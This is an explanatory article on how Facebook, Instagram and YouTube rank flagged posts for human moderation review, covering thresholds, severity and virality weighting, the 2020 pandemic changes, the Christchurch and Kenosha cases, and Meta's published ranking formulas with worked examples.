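# How social media platforms rank posts for human review, and what the ranking misses

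## How a moderation system decides what a person looks at

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. On the largest social networks, software makes most of these decisions. People take the cases where the software's confidence is low, but there are too many of these to review, so the software ranks them. Reviewers decide on posts near the top within minutes and may never reach those near the bottom.

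Much of the public detail on how this works comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Meta staff, reports that in December 2021 around 15,000 reviewers went through more than 2 million pieces of content a day, or about 130 each. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites about the same number of reviewers for the spring of 2023, and 60 billion Facebook posts a month. Together, the figures suggest that people looked at very roughly one post in a thousand, though the dates don't match. The figures are also out of date, since Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently beat the existing ones in the company's tests.

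### From report or flag to decision

A post enters the review system when a user reports it or a classifier flags it. A classifier is a program that estimates, usually from past human decisions, whether a post breaks a particular rule. Each report or flag creates a job, which is a review task for one post. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the simulator that Facebook used to plan its review work, notes that two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. A report against a whole page can create separate jobs for the posts on it.

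The first task is to remove repetition. According to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), Facebook's software handles identical reports together so that reviewers don't judge the same thing repeatedly. Platforms also match known images and videos by their digital fingerprints, but copies are harder to identify when people crop, re-save or edit them. Meta (2022) gives the example of a misleading headline about public health. A screenshot of it that includes the computer's menu bar should count as a copy. Another version looks nearly identical, but two small word changes make the headline true. Loose matching removes the accurate version, while strict matching lets the screenshot through, possibly many times. Either mistake can happen without a reviewer seeing it.

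When a post matches nothing already known, a model estimates whether it is, say, hate speech. Separate software then deletes it, demotes it (shows it to fewer people), sends it to a reviewer or does nothing.

### Two thresholds

The simplest rule for choosing which posts a person reviews uses two cut-offs on the violation probability, which is the classifier's estimate of the chance that a post breaks the rules. Companies also call this likelihood or confidence. The software removes posts above the upper cut-off, called the automatic action threshold, without a human decision. Posts below the lower cut-off stay up without review. Posts between the two go to the review queue, the pool of posts waiting for a human decision. For example, with invented cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.02, the software removes a post at 0.97, leaves up a post at 0.01, and sends a post at 0.4 to the queue.

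Lykouris and Weng argue that Meta's published practice amounts to such a two-threshold rule, though Meta's own descriptions are looser. King and Gotimer wrote that the software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain and otherwise ranks the post for review, which covers only the upper threshold. The lower threshold is less definite in practice. In the system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe, flagged posts sit in a pool, and each time a reviewer becomes free the software picks the post with the highest priority. A doubtful post may therefore be reviewed on a quiet night but not on a busy one. The lower threshold is in effect the point where review capacity runs out, with capacity measured as the number of reviews or reviewer hours available in a given period, language and policy area.

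The argument for having people review the middle band is that their judgement is most likely to change the outcome there. A reviewer who sees a post scored 0.99 will nearly always confirm the score. Lykouris and Weng name two limits to this argument. First, an average can hide a wide spread, so a type of post that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful may deserve review more than a type that is predictably borderline. Second, fixed cut-offs don't adjust to traffic. When posts surge, the middle band fills faster than reviewers can clear it, and when traffic drops, the same cut-offs exclude posts that reviewers would have had time to check.

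Any choice of thresholds trades off two errors: missed violations (false negatives), where a rule-breaking post stays up, and wrongful removals (false positives), where a permitted post is taken down. Raising the upper threshold reduces wrongful removals by software but lengthens the review queue or increases missed violations. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) warns that claims of "accuracy" can hide this trade-off, because a platform that calls a classifier 99% accurate might mean any of several measures. Hate speech made up about 0.1% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right for about 99.9% of views.

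### What goes into the ranking

Makhijani and colleagues describe Facebook's review queue as a set of separate pools, divided by language, region and suspected violation. Reviewers can take jobs only from pools that match their skills, so spare time among German speakers does not help clear a backlog in Burmese. The reviewer clears the post, acts against it or passes it to a colleague, and the hardest cases go to specialists.

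Waiting times also rise sharply with reviewers' workload. In one of the paper's simulations, Facebook moves a queue to reviewers in Texas, which fills 99.6% of their working time, up from 96.4%. The average time to a decision rises from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds (over 22 minutes).

Facebook once reviewed reports largely in the order they arrived. King and Gotimer wrote that by August 2020, software ranked reports by severity, virality and likelihood of violation. Meta's page about review priorities still listed the same factors in November 2024.

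Severity is a number for how much harm a type of violation does if it is real. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined the total impact of bad content as its views multiplied by the impact of each view, but conceded that nobody could compare hate speech with graphic violence numerically. Four years later, Avadhanula and colleagues reported a function that assigns a non-negative number to every type of violation. It is doubtful that anyone had discovered the true exchange rate between harms by then, but a single ranking across different harms requires one, so someone has to choose it.

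Virality is either how fast a post is spreading or how many more views it is predicted to get. The prediction is more useful for ranking, because removing a post can only prevent future views.

The violation probability has a second job in the queue. For the two thresholds it only has to fall on the correct side of a line, but once software multiplies it by other numbers its exact value counts, and so does its calibration: the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all posts scored 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be violations. (The "calibration" in the title of the 2022 Meta paper is a different operation, rescaling the scores of many risk models so that they can be compared with one another.)

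### Four posts and two reviews

Suppose four posts are waiting for review, all between the thresholds. The numbers are invented. The last column is the expected harm of leaving the post alone, which is the product of the other three columns and is measured in views of a severity-1 violation.

| Post | Violation probability | Severity | Expected remaining views | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
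| B | 0.3 | 10 | 500 | 1,500 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| D | 0.6 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

Ranking the posts by probability alone gives the order A, D, B, C, while ranking them by the product gives C, D, B, A. Suppose reviewers can review only two posts, and that they judge them correctly and immediately.

Under the probability order, reviewers see A and D while B and C stay up, with an expected harm of 26,500. Under the product order, reviewers see C and D while A and B stay up, with an expected harm of 2,400, about one-eleventh as much.

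The product order will rarely look better to the reviewers. Nineteen times out of twenty, the reviewer who opens C will find nothing wrong, while A, which is almost certainly a violation, stays up. In each of those cases, the probability order would have done better by an expected 900 units. In the twentieth case, C does break the rules, the harm at stake is 500,000 units, and the product order makes up for all the wasted reviews many times over. With two reviews, the probability order would find 1.5 violations on average and the product order 0.65, so a manager who judged the queue by the share of reviews that end in a removal would pick the wrong ranking.

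This result depends on a small probability being roughly accurate. C stays in the top two as long as its true violation probability is above 0.3%. A classifier that can't distinguish a 5% probability from 0.1% will keep sending popular, harmless posts to reviewers. An automatic action threshold of 0.95 would not reveal this weakness, because both probabilities are far below it.

Neither order puts B first. Its suspected violation is the most serious of the four and has a 30% chance of being real, but few people will see the post. Meta's formula adds a constant to the predicted views to raise the scores of posts like this one. Some rankings leave out severity altogether. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) lists probability alone, and probability times predicted remaining views, among the rules that platforms use.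 Under the second rule, B scores 150 and drops to last place.

### Three ways to escape a person

The usual measure of what this system misses is prevalence, the share of all content views that fall on rule-breaking posts. In Meta's example, a prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having people label the content. The sample doesn't depend on whether anyone reported a post or where it ranked. This gives prevalence a great advantage over the figure Facebook used to put forward, the share of removed posts that its software had found before any user complained. For hate speech, that share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but it counts only posts that Facebook removed, and Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it doesn't show what the company is missing.

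Prevalence also misses some harm. It treats harm as proportional to views, so B would hardly register, and Meta's version leaves out private messages. For the rarest violations, the sample contains too few cases to estimate more than an upper limit. Labeling the sample is also expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, describes a system in which a language model labels the sample. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would use AI tools in its own measurement, starting with the next reports.

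Most importantly, prevalence is a total that combines failures with different causes. Facebook (2019) listed four reasons people see harmful posts: the company catches them late, review takes time, the decision is wrong, or nobody detects or reports them. For a study of ranking, it is more useful to ask where the human decision failed, and there are three possibilities.

A post may never enter the queue, either because no user reports it and its score stays below the lower threshold, or because the software deals with it alone, which can happen even after a user report. According to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public, Facebook acted on roughly 3 to 5% of hate speech, as Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* recounts. Facebook disputed this and pointed to the low prevalence of hate speech. The two figures need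 not conflict, because hateful posts can make up a tiny share of all views while most of them stay online.

A post can also enter the queue but rank too low, like B under either order. It waits while people view it, until a review could prevent little further harm. Makhijani and colleagues note that a whole queue may be left waiting if the reviewers who could work on it also qualify for a higher-priority queue.

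Finally, a person may review the post and get it wrong. Some disagreement between reviewers is unavoidable. In 2024, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on difficult content decisions, considered a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Meta's systems had flagged the video 45 times, and two reviewers had then reached opposite conclusions about it. Specialists found no violation, and the Board agreed.

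A platform can find wrong reviews by having a second person repeat some of them, but it can't do this for posts that nobody reviewed because they never entered the queue or never reached the top of it. This is known as the problem of selective labels. The platform learns the truth only about posts that someone reviewed, and it trains its classifiers on the same skewed sample. In a simulation by Lykouris and Weng, one of two types of post was harmful 95% of the time, but the other type always had the longer queue, and the scheduling rule served the longer queue first. Over 100,000 rounds, nobody reviewed a single post of the harmful type, and the program's estimate of its harm stayed at zero. Their remedy was to reserve a place in the queue for posts whose review would be useful mainly for training the classifier.

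## Facebook and YouTube in 2020: fewer reviewers and a ranked queue

In 2020, Facebook changed how it ordered posts for review. Until then, reviewers had mostly handled posts that users reported, roughly in the order the reports arrived. After the change, software ranked user reports and classifier flags together in one queue. Facebook also lost reviewers at about the same time, when the pandemic sent them home, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

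### The Christchurch livestream

Facebook already moved some reports to the front of its old queue. Its rules for doing so mattered on 15 March 2019, when a gunman attacking mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice president of product management, explained that Facebook accelerated its review of reports made during a live broadcast because a quick response might still bring help to the scene. In 2018 Facebook had extended this treatment to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only if a user reported them for suicide.

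Nobody reported the Christchurch video during the 17 minutes it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. That user and a number of later ones chose a reason other than suicide, so Facebook handled their reports under other procedures, without the accelerated review it gave suicide reports. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

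It is unclear how much difference the slower handling made. The video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 by the time Facebook removed it, but Rosen didn't say how many came after the first report, or how long that report waited. The delay was probably not the main reason the video spread, because a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy elsewhere before Facebook knew about the video. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they were posted.

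A ranked queue might not have done better either. With so few views, the video would have scored low on virality at first, and it didn't trigger the classifiers that might have recognized its severity. Rosen wrote that there were too few examples of such footage to train them. He also worried that if the software wrongly flagged thousands of video-game streams, reviewers could miss a real attack among them. Facebook said it would re-examine its reporting rules so that more categories could get accelerated review.

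### Spring 2020

When Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020, a small number of full-time employees took over at first, and most of the contractors later resumed work from home. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described the new priorities in a May press call (Facebook, 2020). Reviewers would concentrate on child safety, suicide and self-injury, terrorism, and harmful misinformation about Covid-19. Facebook would put first reviews of severe reports ahead of second reviews of milder ones, so it expected to handle far fewer appeals. It had also stopped sampling and labeling posts to measure prevalence.

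YouTube was more explicit about the trade-off. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, the company explained that it could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have left more harmful videos up. Instead, it in effect lowered its automatic action threshold, letting software remove more videos without a human decision, even though it knew some of them would be permitted ones. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals of videos flagged by its software more than tripled.

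The table gives both companies' figures for the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly normal, and the abnormal second quarter. YouTube's removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, although MyJoyOnline gives six million for the first quarter. Appeal and reinstatement numbers come from The Verge Today, and the Facebook and Instagram figures from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). An "action" can be a removal, a warning screen or a disabled account.

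| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | over 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | over 160,000 |
| Facebook: actions on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: actions on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Facebook: actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
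| Instagram: actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1 million | 479,400 |
| Facebook: actions on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |

At YouTube, the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. That is good evidence that the software made more mistakes, but not of how many, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Many had little reason to appeal. According to Axios, 42% of the removed videos had no views, and YouTube mostly didn't issue strikes (penalties against an account) when software acted alone.

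YouTube also said that its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software every quarter. These videos are the most at risk of wrongful removal when the reviewers go home. If reviewers usually clear two million, the lowest number that "millions" can mean, then removing just 8% of them would account for all 160,000 reinstatements. Any further removals of these videos were mistakes that nobody corrected. YouTube didn't estimate how many there were.

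### What the Facebook figures can show

Facebook's enforcement actions fell most for content that depended on human reviewers. On Instagram, actions on self-harm content dropped by 79% and actions on child exploitation content by about half. Actions on hate speech rose because Facebook had expanded the software that finds and removes it. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) attributed the falls to having fewer reviewers.

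Yet suicide and child safety were among the categories that Zuckerberg had said would come first. In August, Rosen told reporters that much of this material is too graphic for people to review at home with their families around them, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). Facebook had begun to bring a small number of reviewers back to the office for it, but a high rank does little for a post when hardly anyone allowed to review it is at work.

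Over 200 moderators described the same problem in *Open letter from content moderators re* (2020), published by Foxglove, a group that supports them. They wrote that managers had told them they should no longer expect to see certain material, such as graphic violence or child abuse, in their review tool. They also said that the software "wasn't up to the job" and that self-harm content stayed up. The moderators were campaigning for hazard pay and the right to work from home, and they gave no counts. Still, their account of the missing categories fits Rosen's.

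Losing one review also means losing more than one removal, because software applies a reviewer's decision to copies of the post. Facebook told reporters that the loss "compounds after a while", according to Silicon Republic. The 79% fall therefore doesn't mean that reviewers looked at 79% fewer posts. When an AFP reporter asked whether human review had fallen by half or to a third, Rosen replied that Facebook had no exact figures and that most reviewers were back online.

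Lost capacity is still the most likely cause of the fall on Instagram. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that actions there recovered in the third quarter to 1.3 million for self-harm and 1.0 million for child exploitation. By August Facebook had many reviewers working again and was already using the new ranking, so the ranking alone can't explain the earlier low numbers. Facebook's own self-harm figures are weaker evidence because they had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. Reviewers left only in mid-March, so something else must also have contributed to that drop.

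These figures don't measure what stayed online. The number of actions can fall because reviewers miss more violations or because users post fewer. Silicon Republic also noted that suspected cases of child exploitation reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children were 106% higher in March 2020 than a year earlier. That makes a drop in violations on Instagram less plausible, though the figure isn't specific to Instagram.

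Prevalence, the usual evidence of missed violations, does not help to settle the question here. For self-harm and child exploitation, Facebook could only estimate an upper limit of 0.05% of views, which was the same in both quarters. Instagram's actions on self-harm could therefore fall by almost four-fifths without changing the published prevalence. For graphic violence and adult nudity on Facebook, the company published no second-quarter prevalence. It also offered few appeals, so the usual evidence of wrongful removals was missing too.

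Rosen said that despite the smaller totals, Facebook had acted on the most harmful content in each category, such as live videos. If so, the ranking worked as intended, and the drop in actions was among milder posts. To check this, an outsider would need the actions broken down by severity, or the number of views posts received before removal. Facebook released neither with the report, and the totals could have come from a good ranking or a poor one.

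### One pool, three factors

The public announcement came on 11 August 2020, in King and Gotimer's post on how Facebook reviews content. On the press call that day, Rosen said the pandemic had sped up a reorganization already under way. CNET reporter Queenie Wong asked how the ranking worked, since a threat of suicide seems equally serious in a live video and in a written post. Rosen answered that the software is meant to assess how severe a post is, whatever its format, and that a written post implying imminent suicide would also rank very high.

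Facebook gave more detail at press briefings in November. VentureBeat reported that the software now gathers user reports and classifier flags into one collection, filters and ranks them, and removes duplicates before reviewers see them. A model trained on the view counts of past posts predicts virality, taking into account current trends and whether only friends can see the post. The software estimates the likelihood of a violation from how closely a post resembles earlier violations. On severity, NDTV reported that Ryan Barnes, a product manager, said Facebook was "prioritising real-world imminent harm above all", with suicide, terrorism and child abuse ahead of spam. She expected more automation for mild violations that are not spreading quickly.

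Facebook did not disclose how it weighted the three factors, so Barnes's phrase could describe two different queues. If imminent harm always comes first, a possible suicide threat outranks even the most popular spam. If severity is only a large number in a calculation, a milder post with enough expected views can rank higher. A strict severity rule would put B first among the four invented posts in the previous section, whereas multiplying the factors put it third. Meta's researchers published formulas only later.

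Facebook also did not disclose its threshold for automatic action. Chris Palow, a Facebook engineer, said that "the bar for automated action is very high" and that software worked unsupervised only where it was as accurate as human reviewers. He gave no direct answer when asked what percentage of posts the software got wrong, according to *Facebook using artificial intelligence to sort content for quicker moderation*, The Business Standard's reprint of a report by The Verge. His comparison would give the software's error rate only if Facebook had published the reviewers' error rate.

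There was also some confusion about whether a person would see every violation. Rappler quoted Barnes as saying that all violations would still receive "some level of review". King and Gotimer had been more candid in August, saying that reviewers would be less likely to look at reports of mild violations that few people were seeing, and would spend more time on appeals and on training and checking the software. Two days after Barnes's briefing, Facebook (2020) announced that automated systems would now be the first to review more content across all types of violation. On its current page about priorities, last updated in November 2024, Meta acknowledges that its software alone may handle a user report, and may decide to do nothing. King and Gotimer's account was the accurate one, and people repeatedly complained that no person had reviewed a report.

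The 2024 page still gives no weights, thresholds or error rates. Its short definitions also differ a little from those of 2020. It describes severity as how likely a post is to lead to harm, which is not the same as how bad the harm would be. It describes virality as how quickly people are sharing the post now, and doesn't mention predicted views. Outsiders can't tell whether the ranking has changed, since these may be simplifications for the public.

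The "one pool" was also still divided by language and subject. Meta's January 2022 page *How technology helps prioritize review* puts routing to suitable reviewers before ranking. A post routed to the wrong reviewers can reach the top of a list quickly and still get the wrong decision.

### The Kenosha Guard event

A serious failure of this kind came two weeks after the August announcement. On 25 August 2020, during protests over a police shooting in Kenosha, Wisconsin, a militia called the Kenosha Guard used an event on its Facebook page to ask people to come armed. That night a 17-year-old shot two people dead. Facebook said it found no evidence that he had followed the page.

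Users had complained to Facebook about the Kenosha Guard event at least 455 times, according to an internal report obtained by BuzzFeed News. That was 66% of all complaints about Facebook events that day, and the next most reported event had 18. Four moderators and a number of automated reviews found no violation in the Kenosha Guard event.

Facebook had banned militia groups of this type earlier in the month. Fortune (2020) reported that Zuckerberg called the decision to leave the page up "an operational mistake" and said the complaints had gone to contractors who didn't recognize the problem. The specialist team for dangerous organizations recognized it on a second review. Zuckerberg suggested that Facebook had then removed both the page and the event, but BuzzFeed News later found from internal discussions that one of the page's administrators had deleted the event. Facebook took down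 the page later that day.

People reviewed the event four times before the shooting, so its rank was not the problem. The case should have gone to specialists, but the volume of complaints apparently did not prompt Facebook to send it to them, and the people who reviewed it were working with a new rule. The internal report, written by an employee, proposed that a sudden rise in complaints about an event should trigger an immediate investigation.

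The number of complaints isn't one of the three published factors, though it could influence the estimated likelihood of violation. If the software merges duplicate reports without keeping and using the count, it treats 455 complaints the same as one. But organized groups can report a harmless post hundreds of times, so it would be safer to use a spike in complaints to decide who looks at a post than to remove the post automatically.

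### Facebook's case, and the doubts

Meta justifies the ranked queue by arguing that the old one wasted reviewers' time. The company's current page says reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and therefore too much time on mild or plainly harmless posts. Many of their decisions also did little to help train the classifiers. King and Gotimer added that the software's flags were often more accurate than users' reports.

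This is a reasonable argument, since a queue that takes reports in order of arrival will sometimes put a rude comment ahead of a suicide threat. But when Meta made it publicly, it didn't give the numbers that would show how large the gain was, such as the share of user reports that were harmless or how long severe posts waited before and after the change. Christchurch and Kenosha also count against the view that classifiers make better use of reviewers' time than users do. In Christchurch the classifiers failed to react, and in Kenosha automated reviews cleared the event that hundreds of users had reported. These two cases show that user reports sometimes contain a warning that the software has missed, though they can't establish how often this happens.

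Critics at the time worried mostly about reports near the bottom of the queue. In October 2020 the Wall Street Journal tested how Facebook handled reported posts and found some of the reviews slow or inconsistent. According to Business Insider, a spokesperson blamed the priority given to content that might go viral. VentureBeat noted that Facebook admitted much of the material in the newspaper's test would have had a low priority because it was unlikely to spread. The ranking was working as intended, but it could delay the review of a threat that only a few people can see.

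Facebook was already responding poorly to user reports before it introduced the ranking. VentureBeat also described an experiment by Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University, who with a colleague reported more than 300 posts that appeared to break Facebook's hate speech rules. Facebook removed only about half. Carlson published the results in January 2020, before the new queue. Her test and the Journal's used different posts, so we can't tell from them whether Facebook's responses improved or got worse.

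Some user reports may never have reached a reviewer. On the August press call, Sarah Frier of Bloomberg raised a finding from an outside civil rights audit that Facebook monitored user reports of voter interference only for overall trends, so moderators tended not to look at them individually. Monika Bickert, who led content policy, replied that people did review posts about voter suppression that Facebook detected or users reported, but she didn't say how many of the reports they reviewed.

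The same gap remained in November, when Facebook published its first prevalence figure for hate speech. Global News reported that the Anti-Defamation League, one of the groups behind that summer's advertising boycott of Facebook, objected that the public still didn't know how many posts users were flagging or whether Facebook acted on them. The objection applies to the ranked queue because posts with few views barely affect prevalence and were also the most likely to end up at the bottom under the new order.

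## Meta's published ranking formulas, 2021–2022

In 2020 Facebook told reporters which three factors its ranking used, but not how it combined them. Two technical papers later explained part of the method. In 2021, Makhijani and colleagues published several formulas that Facebook had tried in QUEST, its simulator for review work. In 2022, Avadhanula and colleagues described how Meta merged the scores of many classifiers into a single ranking, and reported a live test of it. Both papers omit the weights Meta uses, but the formulas show what kind of post the ranking favors.

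### Replaying the queue

QUEST replays past review work using records of the jobs that entered the queues, the hours when reviewers logged in and out, the queues each reviewer could work on, and the views each post collected while it waited. An analyst changes something, such as the ranking formula or the number of reviewers, and the program calculates which posts each reviewer would have handled and when.

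Facebook built a simulator because standard queueing theory didn't fit its review process. The theory usually assumes that work arrives at a steady rate, there are enough staff to handle it, and managers know how much harm a delay does. At Facebook, the rate varied, there were too few reviewers, and nobody knew how severe a post was until someone had reviewed it. Live experiments were also difficult because reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one queue affects the time they have for the others, including any used for comparison.

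The simulator evaluates a ranking partly by its review value, which is the harm that reviews prevent relative to the time and effort they take. Review value depends on predicted views, severity and review time. Makhijani and colleagues don't give an equation, but the simplest version would multiply views by severity and divide by time. Suppose a written post and a long video are equally severe and will each get another 10,000 views. If the post takes 30 seconds to review and the video takes five minutes, reviewing the post prevents ten times as much harm per minute. Ranking this way prevents more harm in the same review time, but long videos wait longer for review.

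The plots in Facebook's paper use simulated data, with the numbers on the vertical axes obscured. The researchers warn that only the direction of the curves is informative, so readers can see that one option beat another but usually not by how much.

### Urgent reports and viral posts

Some reports need a very quick answer. For these, the researchers proposed the following formula:

priority = escalation probability + α × waiting term

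The escalation probability is a classifier's estimate of the chance that someone will have to escalate the job. The waiting term grows with the job's time in the queue, and α sets how much that time counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the waiting term grows by 1 every hour. If α is 0.02, a job with an escalation probability of 0.1 takes 20 hours to rank equally with a new arrival at 0.5. If α is 0.1, it takes four hours. If α is zero, waiting adds nothing to the job's score, and nobody reviews it if enough jobs with higher escalation probabilities keep arriving.

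Facebook had also committed to reviewing every job in these queues within a set time. In the simulations, a larger α led to fewer missed deadlines but longer waits for escalated jobs.

The formula for monitoring viral posts has no waiting term:

priority = predicted views × the largest of 1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂ and w₃p₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that a post is about civic matters, health or Covid-19, and the w's are weights Facebook can choose. If all three weights are 4, a post that is 90% likely to be about health gets a priority of 3.6 times its predicted views. A post that is 20% likely to be about health gets no boost, because 4 times 0.2 is less than 1.

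The researchers raised the three weights together and measured coverage, the share of widely seen posts that someone reviewed. Higher weights increased coverage of the three topics but reduced overall coverage. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain on those topics, with a modest loss of overall coverage.

This formula contains neither severity nor violation probability, so it sends reviewers to popular posts whether or not a classifier suspects a violation. Many of those posts will break no rules, but reviewers will catch some violations that the classifiers had wrongly scored as harmless.

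### Dividing reviewers among queues

Facebook also has to rank the queues themselves. When a reviewer becomes free, the software chooses a segment (a group of queues), then a queue within it, then a job. With a strict ranking, the reviewer always gets work from the highest-ranked segment that still has some, up to any limit on that segment's share of capacity, so jobs in a low-ranked queue can go unreviewed. Alternatively, each segment is assigned a percentage and the software picks segments at random in those proportions, so every queue has some of its jobs reviewed.

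Makhijani and colleagues compared the two approaches on 51 queues in one market, which they divided into segments A, B and C. Most jobs with a high review value were in A and C. The strict version ranked A first, B second and C last. The percentage version gave 40% of reviews to B and 60% to A and C together, with A ranked ahead of C.

The strict ranking cut waiting times for A more sharply as the number of reviewers grew. It also produced more review value when there were few reviewers, because most of them worked on A. With more reviewers, the percentages produced more value, because reviewers reached the valuable jobs in C.

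The strict version put B ahead of C even though C had more of the valuable jobs, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two approaches. The order A, C, B might have beaten both, but the researchers don't report testing it. The result does suggest that percentages give some protection when a platform has ranked its queues badly, which it may not find out if nobody reviews the jobs at the bottom.

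In a simulation, moving a queue to Texas made jobs wait seven times as long, although it increased the work of the reviewers there by only about 3%. They had 1,660 hours available, and their work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653. This cut their spare time from 59 hours to 7, which left almost no quiet periods in which to clear a backlog. A manager who looked only at how busy the reviewers were would have thought the change was a success.

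### Putting many classifiers on one scale

Before 2022 Meta had tried two other ways of combining its classifiers. At first it used a separate classifier for each type of violation and reserved a fixed amount of reviewer time for each type. It then moved to a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which judged a post for all types of violation at once. WPIE was more accurate overall, but specialized classifiers were still more precise on their own types of violation. Engineers also retrained WPIE only occasionally, while violations kept changing.

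Avadhanula and colleagues describe a system that uses specialized models again. Some are machine-learning classifiers trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others are handwritten rules that detect particular phrases. After the 2021 European football championship final, for example, users sent Black players racist comments with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly wrote a rule to detect those emojis in discussions of football and combined it with an estimate of the comment's tone.

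A score of 0.8 from one model may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another, so the software rescales every model's scores according to what reviewers found. It divides the scores into bands and calculates the multiplier for each band that best converts the score into the observed severity, counting harmless posts as zero.

Suppose a hate speech model and a spam model have each given four posts a score of 0.8. Reviewers find that two of the hate speech model's posts are violations with a severity of 4 and the other two are harmless, so the average severity is 2. Only one of the spam model's posts is a violation, with a severity of 1, so the average is 0.25. The software multiplies the hate speech scores in this band by 2.5, which turns 0.8 into 2, and the spam scores by about 0.31, which turns 0.8 into 0.25.

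The rescaled score estimates expected severity by combining the probability of a violation and its severity in one number. Each post gets a rescaled score from every model, and the software keeps only the largest. Engineers can therefore see which model's score sent a post to review, which helps when reviews of some type suddenly increase. But a post with moderate scores from five models ranks no higher than a post with a moderate score from one. The largest of many uncertain estimates also tends to be too high, because it often comes from a model that overestimated.

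### Reviews that teach the software something

The rescaling depends on reviews, so if a new model starts with a low multiplier, nobody looks at the posts it flags and the multiplier never improves. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to spend money on slot machines to learn which ones pay.

Meta therefore ranks posts by an optimistic estimate. The software adds a margin to each multiplier, which is large when few posts in that band have been reviewed and small when many have. The total is an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest value the multiplier could plausibly have. The margin shrinks with the square root of the evidence, so a hundred times as many reviews with similar scores reduce it to a tenth. A new rule starts with a large margin, which raises its posts in the queue. If reviewers keep finding harmless posts, both the rule's multiplier and its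 margin fall, and its posts move down the queue.

The software updates these estimates every five minutes. It gives older posts less weight, by a factor that compounds hourly after they arrive, and ignores posts beyond a certain age. The margin therefore widens again as evidence gets old, and a type of post that reviewers haven't seen for a while gets another chance to be reviewed. This suits short-lived trends like the football emojis, because the software can rely on a rule while it works and drop it afterwards without anyone retraining a classifier.

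### Integrity Value

Expected severity is one half of Meta's measure of what a review is worth. The full formula is:

Integrity Value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The predicted views come from a model that Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues developed for Facebook and described in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020). The model assumes that every view makes further views more likely for a while, for instance because the viewer shares the post. The expected number of further views is the current views per hour divided by the rate at which interest fades. A post with 1,000 views an hour and a fading rate of 0.1 per hour should get 10,000 more views, about 63% of them in the next ten hours. The researchers tested the model on public posts from Facebook pages, and it may perform differently on posts that only friends or group members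 can see.

The constant moves severe posts with few views higher in the ranking, but Meta doesn't publish its value. The table uses a made-up value of 5,000 for the four invented posts from earlier. The second column is the violation probability multiplied by the severity.

| Post | Expected severity | Expected remaining views | Product without the constant | Integrity Value with 5,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
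| A | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 5,400 |
| B | 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 16,500 |
| C | 0.25 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,250 |
| D | 1.2 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 8,400 |

The constant lifts B, the most serious suspected violation, from third place to second, ahead of D. With two reviews available, reviewers now see C and B instead of C and D. The expected harm that remains, counted only in views, rises from 2,400 to 3,300 because one of the two reviews now goes to a dangerous post that few people will see.

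The size of the constant determines how often Meta accepts that trade-off. In this example, B passes D when the constant exceeds 500 and passes C when it exceeds about 8,500. With a very large constant, views hardly matter and the posts are ranked by expected severity: B, D, A, C. Meta can therefore use this one number to shift the whole queue's priority between protecting the largest audience and catching the worst violations, but people outside the company can't tell what value it has chosen.

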